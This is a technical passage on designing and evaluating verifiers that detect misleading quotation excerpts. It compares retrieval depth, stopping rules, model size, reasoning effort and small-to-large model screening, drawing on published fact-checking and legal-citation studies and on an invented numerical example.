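In the third comparison, both verifiers end with twenty passages. If the one that makes four calls has higher recall, the earlier passages probably helped it write better queries later. Its recall needs to be noticeably higher to justify reading two and a half times as many tokens.

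Comparing stopping rules needs no extra runs, because the builder can let the verifier make all four calls for every excerpt, save its score after each one, and work out afterwards what the result would have been under each rule. The false positive rate must be measured over the whole procedure rather than for each call. If the verifier can flag an excerpt after any of four calls, and each call has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 19% of faithful excerpts will be flagged.

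Unlike a wider window, a longer search can lower coverage when the judge can read only a limited amount of text. In the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the judge reads at most eight passages, and a new passage can push out an old one. Their most active search procedure found the complete evidence for 98 Wikipedia claims but passed it on to the judge for only 85. Builders should therefore measure coverage on the text that reaches the judge.

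### Passages per call in VeriTrail

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) has the most detailed published figures on retrieval depth. It tests methods for finding claims in AI-written text that the source material doesn't support, which is a different task from detecting misleading excerpts. One of its datasets, DiverseSumm+, has 560 claims from answers about a collection of 1,479 news articles. In the simplest search method tested, a program retrieved the 600-token chunks most similar to a claim, and GPT-4o judged whether the chunks supported it.

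The table gives their results on a subset of the claims. The published percentages imply that this subset had 44 unsupported claims and 135 supported ones. The intervals and d-prime, which measures how well the method separates the two classes, are calculated from those counts. The costs are for the full dataset.

| Chunks retrieved | Unsupported claims caught (95% interval) | Supported claims wrongly rejected | d-prime | Cost per claim |
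|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.5% (40–68%) | 12.6% | 1.26 | $0.03 |
| 15 | 47.7% (34–62%) | 7.4% | 1.39 | $0.04 |
| 25 | 40.9% (28–56%) | 6.7% | 1.27 | $0.06 |

When given five times as much text, GPT-4o accepted more claims, both supported and unsupported. It caught 18 unsupported claims instead of 24, but it also wrongly rejected fewer supported ones. D-prime hardly changed, so much of the fall in recall looks like a shift of threshold.

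The fall may also be partly chance. If the verifier, given 25 chunks, missed six claims it had caught with five and caught no new ones, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it missed seven and caught one new one, the figure would be 7%. The reported percentages are consistent with either case.

There is also a reason not to expect the same fall with misleading excerpts. When a search finds no evidence for an ordinary claim, the judge rejects the claim, so shallow retrieval produces many flags. A misleading excerpt comes with a quotation that seems to support its claim, so the judge accepts the claim if the search finds nothing more. Retrieving more passages should therefore tend to reduce flags in VeriTrail's task and increase them in this one.

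On FABLES+, a dataset of claims from summaries of 22 books, the same method caught 19 of 31 unsupported claims with 5 chunks, 20 with 15 and 19 with 25. It wrongly rejected 28% of supported claims with 5 chunks, 19% with 15 and 21% with 25. Fifteen chunks thus did better than five, at $0.12 per claim instead of $0.06, while 25 cost $0.21 and brought no further gain.

Metropolitansky and Larson also tried giving a model all the articles at once. On the full DiverseSumm+ dataset, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 70% of unsupported claims this way but wrongly rejected 55% of supported ones, at $3.37 per claim. GPT-4o with fifteen retrieved chunks caught 57.5% and wrongly rejected 9.5%, at $0.04 per claim. These results come from two different models, both now old, and the newer models in Sauron's tests handled a full log much better.

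These figures leave out some difficult claims, because the researchers excluded a claim from every method's scores if the judge answered "Inconclusive" under any of them. This removed 4% of the claims in FABLES+ and 8% in DiverseSumm+. The researchers report only marginal differences when they instead counted every such answer as correct or as incorrect. A verifier in use still has to handle these cases, and if its builder chooses to pass them, an inconclusive verdict on a misleading excerpt should count as a miss.

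### Stopping after one negative verdict or three

VeriTrail itself is more elaborate and relies on a record of how an AI system produced a text in stages, for instance by summarising articles and then summarising the summaries. It checks a claim against the last summaries first, then against the texts they were made from, and so on back to the articles. At each stage, a model selects the relevant sentences and gives a verdict. The check stops after a set number of negative verdicts in a row.

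| Dataset (subset) | Negative verdicts needed | Unsupported claims caught (95% interval) | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Precision | Cost per claim (full dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseSumm+ | 1 | 88.6% (76–95%) | 17.6% | 61.9% | $1.22 |
| DiverseSumm+ | 3 | 50.0% (36–64%) | 2.9% | 84.6% | $2.12 |
| FABLES+ | 1 | 83.9% (67–93%) | 23.0% | 38.2% | $0.90 |
| FABLES+ | 3 | 80.6% (64–91%) | 5.5% | 71.4% | $1.20 |

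Any claim flagged after three negative verdicts in a row would also have been flagged under the shorter rule, which requires only one. Requiring more negative verdicts can therefore only remove flags, apart from random variation between runs. The builder needs to know whether the removed flags are mostly false alarms.

On FABLES+, the longer rule lost one correct flag and removed 32 false alarms. On DiverseSumm+, it lost 17 correct flags and removed 20 false alarms. On the full DiverseSumm+ dataset, recall fell from 89.8% to 55.9% and the false positive rate fell from 23.8% to 3.3%, so d-prime was about 2.0 under both rules. Spending the extra $0.90 per claim seems to have done little more there than make the threshold stricter, although d-prime is a rough guide when the false positive rates are so far apart.

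Checking in several stages did help. The researchers combined the tracing with simple retrieval of five chunks per stage, and stopped at the first negative verdict. This caught 40 of the 44 unsupported claims in the DiverseSumm+ subset, while a single retrieval of five chunks caught 24. It also wrongly rejected 26% of supported claims instead of 13%, because each added stage was another chance to reject a claim. Even so, d-prime rose from about 1.3 to 2.0. A verifier of quotations can't copy the method directly, since a source document doesn't come with a record of the stages that produced it.

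### How much text to search in one prompt

VeriTrail splits long texts across several prompts when it selects sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson varied the size of each prompt from 20 to 320 sentences. The published percentages for this experiment imply 49 unsupported claims in the DiverseSumm+ subset and 31 in FABLES+.

| Sentences per prompt | DiverseSumm+: caught | DiverseSumm+: wrongly rejected | FABLES+: caught | FABLES+: wrongly rejected |
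|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 of 49 | 19% | 28 of 31 | 28% |
| 40 | 44 of 49 | 19% | 25 of 31 | 23% |
| 80 | 37 of 49 | 24% | 26 of 31 | 27% |
| 160 | 45 of 49 | 26% | 28 of 31 | 26% |
| 320 | 44 of 49 | 26% | 29 of 31 | 30% |

They expected short prompts to lose context. If one prompt ends with "John began his career at Company A" and the next starts with "He later worked at Company B", the model can't tell who "he" is. They also expected long prompts to make the model overlook relevant sentences. Overall performance on both datasets was lower at 320 sentences than at 160, so they suggest there may be a tipping point.

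The evidence for a tipping point is weak. At 320 sentences, the method caught as many or nearly as many unsupported claims as at any other size, and the decline on FABLES+ came from wrongly rejecting more supported claims. On DiverseSumm+, recall was lowest at 80 sentences (95% interval 62% to 85%) and highest at 160 (81% to 97%). Prompt length alone doesn't explain a drop in recall at 80 sentences that disappears at 160.

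One of VeriTrail's errors is directly relevant to quotations. An article reported that Nike's apparel units had declined in a region, and a heading several lines earlier identified the region as North America. The model selected the right sentence but not the heading, so it raised a false alarm by rejecting a correct claim about North America. Retrieved passages, like windows, should therefore include the headings above them.

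### When more calls add nothing

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether additional searches improve a verdict. They used a model with 9 billion parameters to check 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 (which adds claims written to defeat fact-checking systems) and AVeriTeC (real-world claims with evidence from the web). The claims have no quotation attached, and the possible verdicts include "not enough information".

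They compared a single search with three longer procedures. In the gate procedure, the model judges after each search whether the evidence is sufficient, and can search up to three times. In the ledger procedure, it plans up to three questions, then follows up on those that remain open. In the tool agent procedure, it chooses its own searches, up to six per claim. They checked the Wikipedia claims against 20.8 million passages, and each AVeriTeC claim against a collection of archived web pages.

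| Procedure | Model calls per claim | Wikipedia claims whose complete evidence reached the judge (of 128) | Accuracy on FEVER | Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 | Accuracy on AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1.0–1.1 | 109 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Gate | 2.3–2.7 | 110 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Ledger | 4.6 | 112 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Tool agent | 7.7–10.9 | 85 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

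Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between two runs of the same procedure. When the researchers repeated the single search, its accuracy was 66.0%, 51.6% and 38.0%, even though the judge received the same prompt for all but one claim. In a later run with less of this variation, the gate gained 1.0, 4.3 and 1.0 points over a single search. It corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the tool agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%.

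The single search didn't deliver all the evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, and the gate recovered it for only one. For 245 of the 293 claims, the judge received the same prompt with the gate as with the single search, either because the model rated the text it had as sufficient or because its extra searches didn't change the selection.

Many errors occurred after the search had succeeded. In an easier version of the test, the researchers kept only the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so a single search returned all the evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The system still gave a wrong answer for 62 claims, and the judge had all the evidence for 56 of them. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it gave "supported" as its verdict. A rule that checks verdicts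 against the cited passages detected the conflict and changed the answer to "not enough information".

Some of these rules did more harm than good. One required a second review whenever a claim seemed to report someone's words. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct, and sent one claim for review only because the text contained the word "declared". A builder should save the judge's verdict before and after any such rule. For each misleading excerpt that passes, the builder can use the saved records to tell whether the search missed the correction, the selection dropped it, the judge misread it, or a later rule overturned a correct flag.

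Extra searching has helped on questions where the answer is hard to find. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini search for the answer to each of 200 difficult questions several times, starting from scratch each time. FineVerify breaks the question into smaller conditions, checks each candidate answer against all of them, and selects the answer that meets the most. Accuracy was 49.5% with one search, 60.5% with four, 67.5% with twelve and 70.0% with sixteen. Each added search raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points up to four searches, 0.9 points between four and twelve, and 0.6 points between twelve and sixteen.

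With four searches, FineVerify selected a correct answer 99.2% of the time when at least one search had found it. This implies that the searches found a correct answer for only about 61% of the questions, so coverage was the main limit. Its searches were independent, whereas those of the gate and the ledger built on text already read. Independent searches may recover better from a bad first query, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure. Choosing among answers is easier in one respect than checking an excerpt, because a correct answer satisfies every condition, while nothing in a faithful excerpt confirms that no correction exists.

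### Reading further only when unsure

To save money, an adaptive verifier reads further only when it is uncertain. For example, it might pass any excerpt that scores below 0.2, flag any that scores above 0.8, and read further for the rest. Suppose it starts with the ten-sentence window and reads the whole document for the 10% of excerpts that score in between. It then reads an average of 1,880 tokens per excerpt, compared with 10,300 for reading every document in full.

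Under this rule, the verifier reads more context only for excerpts that already look doubtful, so it misses the most deceptive ones, since a misleading excerpt by definition looks convincing on its own. The street-lamp excerpt, for example, scores 0.15 with three sentences on each side. An adaptive verifier that began with that window would pass it immediately and never reach the correction in the eleventh sentence.

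This limits recall no matter how well the model reads. In the invented test set, the ten-sentence window misses 123 of the 300 misleading excerpts. If 100 of those score below 0.2, the verifier reads further for only the other 23. Even if it caught all 23, recall would rise only from 59% to 67%.

FineVerify's stopping rule would have the same problem here. FineVerify stops as soon as it finds an answer that meets every condition according to the evidence. This is sensible when the aim is to find such an answer, but a misleading excerpt can appear to meet every condition before the search begins. An adversary who knows the rule could also choose a confidently worded, self-contained sentence that states a claim the source often repeats, so that the first search returns more apparent support.

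The verifier could avoid this by stopping early only when it flags an excerpt. But it would then have to read the whole document for nearly every faithful excerpt. If one excerpt in a hundred is misleading, it would read about 10,580 tokens per excerpt, slightly more than if it had read the whole document from the start.

A compromise that takes less compute is to require a minimum amount of reading before any excerpt can pass, including at least one search for text that would defeat the claim. Whether the verifier reads further can depend on something other than the model's confidence, such as whether the claim is causal or the document has a limitations section. The verifier also needs a default verdict for when its budget runs out. Sauron marks unresolved criteria as unmet, but an excerpt verifier that flagged every unresolved case would flag most faithful excerpts, because searches on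 faithful excerpts never find anything decisive.

Saved scores from full readings of the test set show exactly how many misleading excerpts the verifier would pass if it stopped early. Random checks in daily use are much less informative because, at the rates in this example, full readings of 500 randomly chosen excerpts that the verifier passed early would turn up only about two misleading ones. The test set should therefore include excerpts deliberately chosen to look conclusive, with corrections beyond the verifier's first window.

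## Model size and reasoning effort when the text read is held constant

A larger model may catch more misleading excerpts because it interprets the same text better, or because it reads more text. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) gave several models search tools and asked them to find false citations in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average and found 84.4% of the false citations, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B took 7.5 steps and found 41.1%. Without the tools, they found 58.2% and 35.1%, a gap about half as wide. Much of GPT-5's lead therefore came from searching. To measure the effect of size alone, a builder has to give every model the same excerpt, claim and window, and reset the threshold for each model.

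### What can stand in for size

Developers of open models publish parameter counts, but most commercial developers do not. A builder who tests commercial models needs another measure of size, and each of the usual substitutes has a weakness.

Price per token is public, but it also depends on hardware, demand and profit, and it can change sharply after a model's release.

Model tiers within one family, such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, probably reflect size, but they may also differ in training. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that each developer's smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references, but warns that the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training. It gives the same warning about newer models, whose training data extends to later dates.

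A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks and can be used to compare models from different developers. But a model's score depends on its training and often on how long it reasons, as well as on its size. A chart of recall against the index can't show which of these raised recall, and a high score may come from mathematics or programming benchmarks.

The cleanest test of model size uses an open model family with several published sizes. For commercial models, the builder should give the models' names and prices and not label the axis "size".

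### Real citations moved to the wrong page

The most detailed comparison of models on nearly fixed text comes from law. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models notice that a cited case does not support the statement it accompanies. The citations came from two public collections, about 2,000 from court opinions and about 750 from legal briefs. Verma kept the original prose and changed only the citation, in one of three ways:

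- An easy change replaced the case with one from an unrelated document.
- A medium change replaced it with another case that the same document cites. Only the court opinions allowed this.
- A hard change kept the case and altered only the page number.

Verma tested fourteen configurations of thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each read the paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole cited case if the citation gave no page, then answered yes or no and gave a reason.

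Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each collection without seeing the labels. They agreed with the labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. So some altered citations may still support their statements by chance. If so, a model that accepted one was right, and its measured recall is slightly too low.

The models caught 93% to 100% of the easy changes and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. The figures for briefs are less certain, with a margin of error of at least six points, because at most 145 citations in the briefs had a page number to alter.

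In one wrong-page case, a court opinion quoted the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something very similar, which it does not. In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, its explanation referred to supporting text that was not on the page. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the paragraph contained a verbatim quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a string match would have caught most of those errors.

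A misleading excerpt, by contrast, passes any string match. Its supporting words are in the source, so the model has to detect that other text undoes them, whereas with a wrong page it has to detect that support is missing. The wrong-page figures are therefore not estimates of recall for misleading excerpts. They do show that models can accept a citation because the source is about the right subject, a mistake that would also let misleading excerpts through.

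Models may notice that a text contradicts a claim more easily than that it doesn't address the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models complete court opinions with 3,396 claims about them. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. However, the claims came without quotations that made them look true, and such quotations could make contradictions harder to notice.

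### Ranking the models with d-prime

Recall alone is a poor way to rank Verma's models, because their false positive rates range from 4% to 44%. The table shows the results for wrong pages in court opinions. The last three columns come from a stricter prompt, discussed below. The d-prime values, calculated from the published rates, measure how well a model separates good citations from bad ones.

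| Model | Recall | False positives | d-prime | Recall, strict | False positives, strict | d-prime, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 1.41 | 77.9% | 36.4% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.39 | 51.5% | 5.1% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.3% | 11.9% | 1.39 | 72.9% | 19.5% | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 1.39 | 67.7% | 13.7% | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.37 | 73.2% | 19.5% | 1.48 |
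| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 1.33 | 68.8% | 16.9% | 1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 1.28 | 62.0% | 14.0% | 1.39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.6% | 9.8% | 1.13 | 63.4% | 16.4% | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9% | 12.8% | 1.08 | 57.6% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 48.5% | 15.6% | 0.97 | 66.3% | 22.6% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 11.2% | 0.92 | 66.2% | 22.7% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.66 | 77.5% | 49.3% | 0.77 |
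| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.0% | 20.0% | 0.64 | 58.7% | 28.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5% | 43.7% | 0.40 | 82.6% | 64.2% | 0.57 |

With the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest recall but one of the highest d-primes, while GPT-4o has the highest recall but the third-lowest d-prime. The top four d-primes are too close to rank.

Verma concludes that larger models do better, but not predictably, and notes that Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than either of the smaller Sonnet models. The pattern is more regular when measured by d-prime. In each of the three OpenAI pairs, the full model's d-prime is 0.2 to 0.3 higher than its mini version's, although GPT-4.1-mini had higher recall than GPT-4.1. Opus 4.6's d-prime is 0.11 higher than Sonnet 4.6's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are level.

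Opus 4.6's high rank depends on d-prime's assumption of equal variance, because the model's false positive rate is much lower than the others'. If each model instead detected some wrong pages with certainty and flagged the rest as often as it flags good citations, Opus 4.6 would detect 34% of the wrong pages and Sonnet 4.6 would detect 40%. On the briefs, Opus 4.6 ranks only sixth by d-prime. But some comparisons don't need either assumption. With the stricter prompt, Opus 4.6 caught more wrong pages and raised fewer false alarms than either Sonnet model with the original prompt.

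The false positive rates also appear to combine citations with and without page numbers, while the wrong-page test uses only citations with page numbers. A single page contains less evidence than a whole case, so models might wrongly flag good page citations more often than the combined rate suggests. If Opus 4.6's true false positive rate on citations with page numbers were 8% instead of 4%, its d-prime would be 1.06.

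### Did the stricter prompt make models more selective?

Verma's stricter prompt told the models to check that quoted words appear on the page and judge whether that page supports the specific statement rather than just the topic. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. Recall rose for every model, but so did the false positive rate. Verma concluded that the prompt made the models more sceptical overall, not more selective.

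For most of the models, recall rose partly because they flagged more citations of every kind and partly because they told good citations from bad ones more accurately. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 38.4% to 66.2%, while its false positive rate rose from 11.2% to 22.7%. If only its threshold had changed, its original d-prime of 0.92 would give a recall of about 57% at the new false positive rate. So roughly two-thirds of its gain in recall came from a lower threshold for flagging citations, and the rest from better discrimination.

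D-prime rose for twelve of the fourteen configurations. It rose most for Opus 4.6, where a change of threshold would explain only about 4 of the 15 points of added recall. It stayed level for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate tripled. If we instead assume that a model recognises some wrong pages with certainty, all fourteen improved. Scores for each citation would show which assumption is right, but the models answered only yes or no.

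GPT-5's recall rose by 14.1 points where the paragraph contained a verbatim quotation and by 10.5 points where it did not, so string matching does not explain all of the improvement.

### A larger model that decided less often

Open models let researchers compare known model sizes. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), whose study of repeated searches appeared in the previous section, also ran a test without searching. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* took 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC and used a fixed packet of passages for each, usually eight. Each packet mixed answers that human annotators had collected as evidence with passages written for other claims. Each model had to choose between "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

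They also tested two ways of using more computation with a small model. In one, the model read the packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and they took the majority verdict. In the other, which they call a Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for or against the claim. Software checks that the quotations are in the packet, and an auditor judges what each one establishes without knowing which side it was meant to support. The software then derives a verdict from the findings that pass the audit, or gives no verdict.

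| Procedure | Correct (of 300) | Supported claims correct (of 105) | Refuted claims correct (of 105) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one reading | 186 | 72 | 74 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, one reading | 156 | 44 | 73 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one reading | 157 | 44 | 76 | 3,909 | 59 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, one reading | 99 | 19 | 38 | 3,585 | 18 |
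| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 74 | 83 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Tribunal | 164 | 69 | 61 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, Tribunal | 156 | 50 | 71 | 16,709 | 299 |

The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one by 10 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 15). Both models recognised almost the same number of refuted claims. Most of the difference came from supported claims, where the larger model often answered "not enough information". If a verifier flagged every claim it did not find supported, it would wrongly flag 33 of the 105 supported claims with the smaller model and 61 with the larger one.

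In one claim, two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. The small model accepted this as support, as the annotators had, but the large model did not. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the large model followed it more literally.

This looks like a difference in threshold, and another part of the study supports that. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the annotated evidence and left only unrelated passages, the small model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and the large one on 21. Treating a definite verdict as a flag that the evidence is present gives a d-prime of 1.52 for the small model and 1.44 for the large one. The larger model therefore gave definite verdicts less readily but was no better at distinguishing when it had enough evidence.

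The researchers developed the prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to four bits per parameter, and switched reasoning off, so the result does not show that large models are worse verifiers. A prompt written for the 27B model might reverse the order. The result is still a good reason to reset the threshold for each model size, because a more cautious model can look less able when the threshold is not tuned for it.

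Adding roles did no better than repeating the reading. On its own, the small model's Tribunal gave fewer correct verdicts than a single reading, because it reached no verdict on 132 claims. Using the single reading's verdict for those claims raised the total to 195 correct, one fewer than the vote of five at a similar cost. Putting the larger model in the auditor's role gave 153 correct verdicts, and putting it in the other roles gave 161, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

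The Tribunal also made an error close to a misleading excerpt in a test where the real evidence had been removed. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and a passage about an unrelated story mentioned "a prank website called React 365". Both proposing roles quoted it against the claim, and the quotation check passed. The 9B auditor accepted the quotation as refuting the claim, but the 27B auditor, given the same quotation, did not.

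Among larger open models, size is also a weak guide to accuracy. In tests by Demir and Canbaz, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 9.0% for gpt-oss-120b and 6.2% for Qwen3-235B, but Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than Llama's 70 billion. Llama did best on claims that credited the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge or a dissenting judge's view to the majority. It was right on 93% of these, compared with 89% for Qwen3-235B and 77% for gpt-oss-120b.

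### Reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. More reasoning adds computation but no source text, so its effect needs to be measured separately, with the model, prompt and window unchanged.

In Verma's test, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's recall for wrong pages in court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%, and lowered its false positive rate from 15.6% to 13.1%. Because both rates improved, a change of threshold can't explain the gain. On briefs, recall rose from 64.0% to 82.0% with almost no change in false positives.

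A smaller experiment by Verma comes closer to testing misleading excerpts. It replaced a cited case with an earlier one that the cited case discusses but distinguishes, meaning the court explained why the earlier ruling did not apply. GPT-5.4 caught 73.5% of these substitutions without reasoning and 97.1% with high reasoning effort, again with slightly fewer false alarms. The experiment included only about 34 such citations, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

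The benefit of more reasoning effort varies widely by model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and at high effort. High effort raised reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and the cost from $7.07 to $28.61, but agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%. For GPT-OSS-120B, agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest.

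More reasoning can also do harm. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests whether models make false statements about simulated worlds, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% with no reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about causes. GPT-5.5's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every reasoning setting. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), reasoning raised the recall of Qwen3 models on fabricated content and made them answer "uncertain" less often. This may partly reflect a change in the models' threshold for flagging content, like the false alarms that reasoning added for Qwen3-VL-235B on misleading news previews.

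Spending on reasoning also leaves less money for reading. At the GPT-5.6-Sol prices used earlier, the ten-sentence window with 1,000 tokens of reasoning costs 2.34 cents. Without reasoning, the same money would buy 5,850 input tokens, enough for 110 sentences on each side. Reasoning can't supply a correction that lies outside the ten-sentence window.

### Results on newer models

Developers have since released successors to the newest models in Verma's test. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on a similar task, using the Claude Code agent. It found 62.8% of the false citations, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5, in different agent software, found 84.4% of the false citations, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. It caught just 52.8% of wrong page numbers. These agents had to find the cited pages themselves, and about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text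 or no page numbers, so the results don't measure reading alone.

The document questions from Sourati and colleagues are a cleaner test of recent models. When given only the supporting pages, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than GPT-5.5. But the questions test whether a model can find an answer, so they don't show whether it will reject a persuasive quotation.

### Trading size for reading

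A fixed amount of compute can run a large model on a short passage or a small model on a long one. At two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to read a whole document of 10,300 tokens, or 1.9 × 10¹⁴ with attention included. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ to read the 850 tokens of the ten-sentence window.

To compare the two models in the invented example, suppose the small model has the same use rates as before (the shares of excerpts it flags when the correction is in view). The large model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and its use rate falls more slowly as the text grows. Both models have a false positive rate of 5%.

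| Window (sentences on each side) | 8B: use rate | 8B: recall | 8B: operations (trillions) | 70B: use rate | 70B: recall | 70B: operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 39% | 7 | 0.95 | 41% | 63 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 59% | 14 | 0.94 | 63% | 120 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 69% | 48 | 0.92 | 79% | 410 |
| Whole document | 0.66 | 66% | 193 | 0.88 | 88% | 1,581 |

With a ten-sentence window, the large model gains only four points over the small one, because the window contains the correction for just 65% of the misleading excerpts. Even a perfect reader would catch only about 67%, including the few it flags by chance. The cheapest improvement is to widen the small model's window to fifty sentences. With wider windows, the small model gets worse, and higher recall requires the large model.

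To compare the models at equal compute, the builder sets the large model's window so that both models use the same number of operations. The small model uses 193 trillion operations on the whole document, enough for the large model to read about twenty sentences on each side. If that window covers 72% of the corrections and the use rate is 0.94, the large model's recall is 69%. This is higher than the small model's 66% on the whole document, but the small model also reaches 69% with fifty sentences, using a quarter of the operations.

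Real models may have a larger or smaller gap in use rates. Sourati and colleagues' results suggest that the gap can be wide, because having to read every page hurt Muse Glimmer 30B far more than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Charting size and window together

The builder needs results for every combination of model and window. A useful chart has window size on the horizontal axis, recall on the vertical axis and one line per model. Parallel lines mean that a larger window raises recall equally for every model, while lines that spread apart mean that the larger model makes better use of long text. A second chart, with operations or dollars on the horizontal axis, shows which combinations are worth using.

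In the invented example, widening the window from ten to fifty sentences raises recall by 10 points for the small model and 16 for the large one. If each gain has a margin of error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the six-point difference between the gains has a margin of about 7, so 300 misleading excerpts would not be enough to confirm it. From fifty sentences to the whole document, the large model gains 9 points and the small one loses 3, a 12-point difference that is large enough to detect. The document bootstrap can give the interval for the difference directly if each repetition recalculates all four recalls.

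*Beyond Verdicts* (2026) reports that the best input for scientific fact-checking depended on the model. GPT-5 did best with full studies, while Qwen3-32B did best with selected passages. Qwen3-32B correctly labelled 77.0% of false claims "incorrect" with selected passages and 73.4% with full studies, a difference of about three of the 84 claims each model was given. The score also leaves out true claims, so it can't distinguish better reading from a greater tendency to answer "incorrect".

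### When a small model should screen for a large one

In a screening arrangement, the small model checks every excerpt and sends only the suspicious ones to the large model. If it sends a share s, then

cost per excerpt = cost of the small model + s × cost of the large model.

The large model reads only the excerpts that the small model flags, so recall can't exceed the share of misleading excerpts that the small model flags. The builder should therefore set the small model's threshold so that its false positive rate is well above 5%, and set the large model's threshold so that the rate for the whole procedure is 5%.

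Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model reads fifty sentences on each side of every excerpt and sends on 30% of the faithful excerpts and 253 of the 300 misleading ones. The 70-billion-parameter model then reads the whole document for each excerpt it receives. It can flag one in six of the faithful excerpts it receives and still flag only 5% of all faithful excerpts. If it flags 243 of the 253 misleading ones, recall is 81%. When one excerpt in a hundred is misleading, this takes an average of about 530 trillion operations per excerpt, a third of what the large model would need to read every document. But recall is 7 points below the 88% the large model would reach that way. Having the large model read fifty sentences on each side of every excerpt would take 410 trillion operations, with recall only 2 points lower than with screening. Screening is a modest improvement here, and it would be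 a poor choice if the small model were slightly worse at it.

Demir and Canbaz suggest that chains of verifiers could reduce errors, because different models fail on different claims. At least three of their seven models failed on 290 claims, but all seven failed on only 8. This is encouraging for having models vote, but it is a problem when a small model screens excerpts for a large one, because the large model never sees the misleading excerpts that the small model misses, including those it would have caught.

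Pavlíček and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen, which often failed on different claims. Only the larger model was right on 20 claims, and only the smaller was right on 50. They also measured how much the models' errors overlap beyond what accuracy predicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. The two Qwen sizes scored 0.52, while the 27B Qwen model and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.78. So errors can overlap more between models from different developers than between two sizes from the same family.

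Published results can show roughly how many flags would be lost if a small model screened claims first. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used both MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, and a general language model to judge 2,000 claims made by Reddit's AI search. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, the language model flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%. If the language model had read only the claims MiniCheck flagged, it would have read less than a third of the total and kept 79% of its flags. Nobody established which flags were correct, so the lost 21% may include false alarms.

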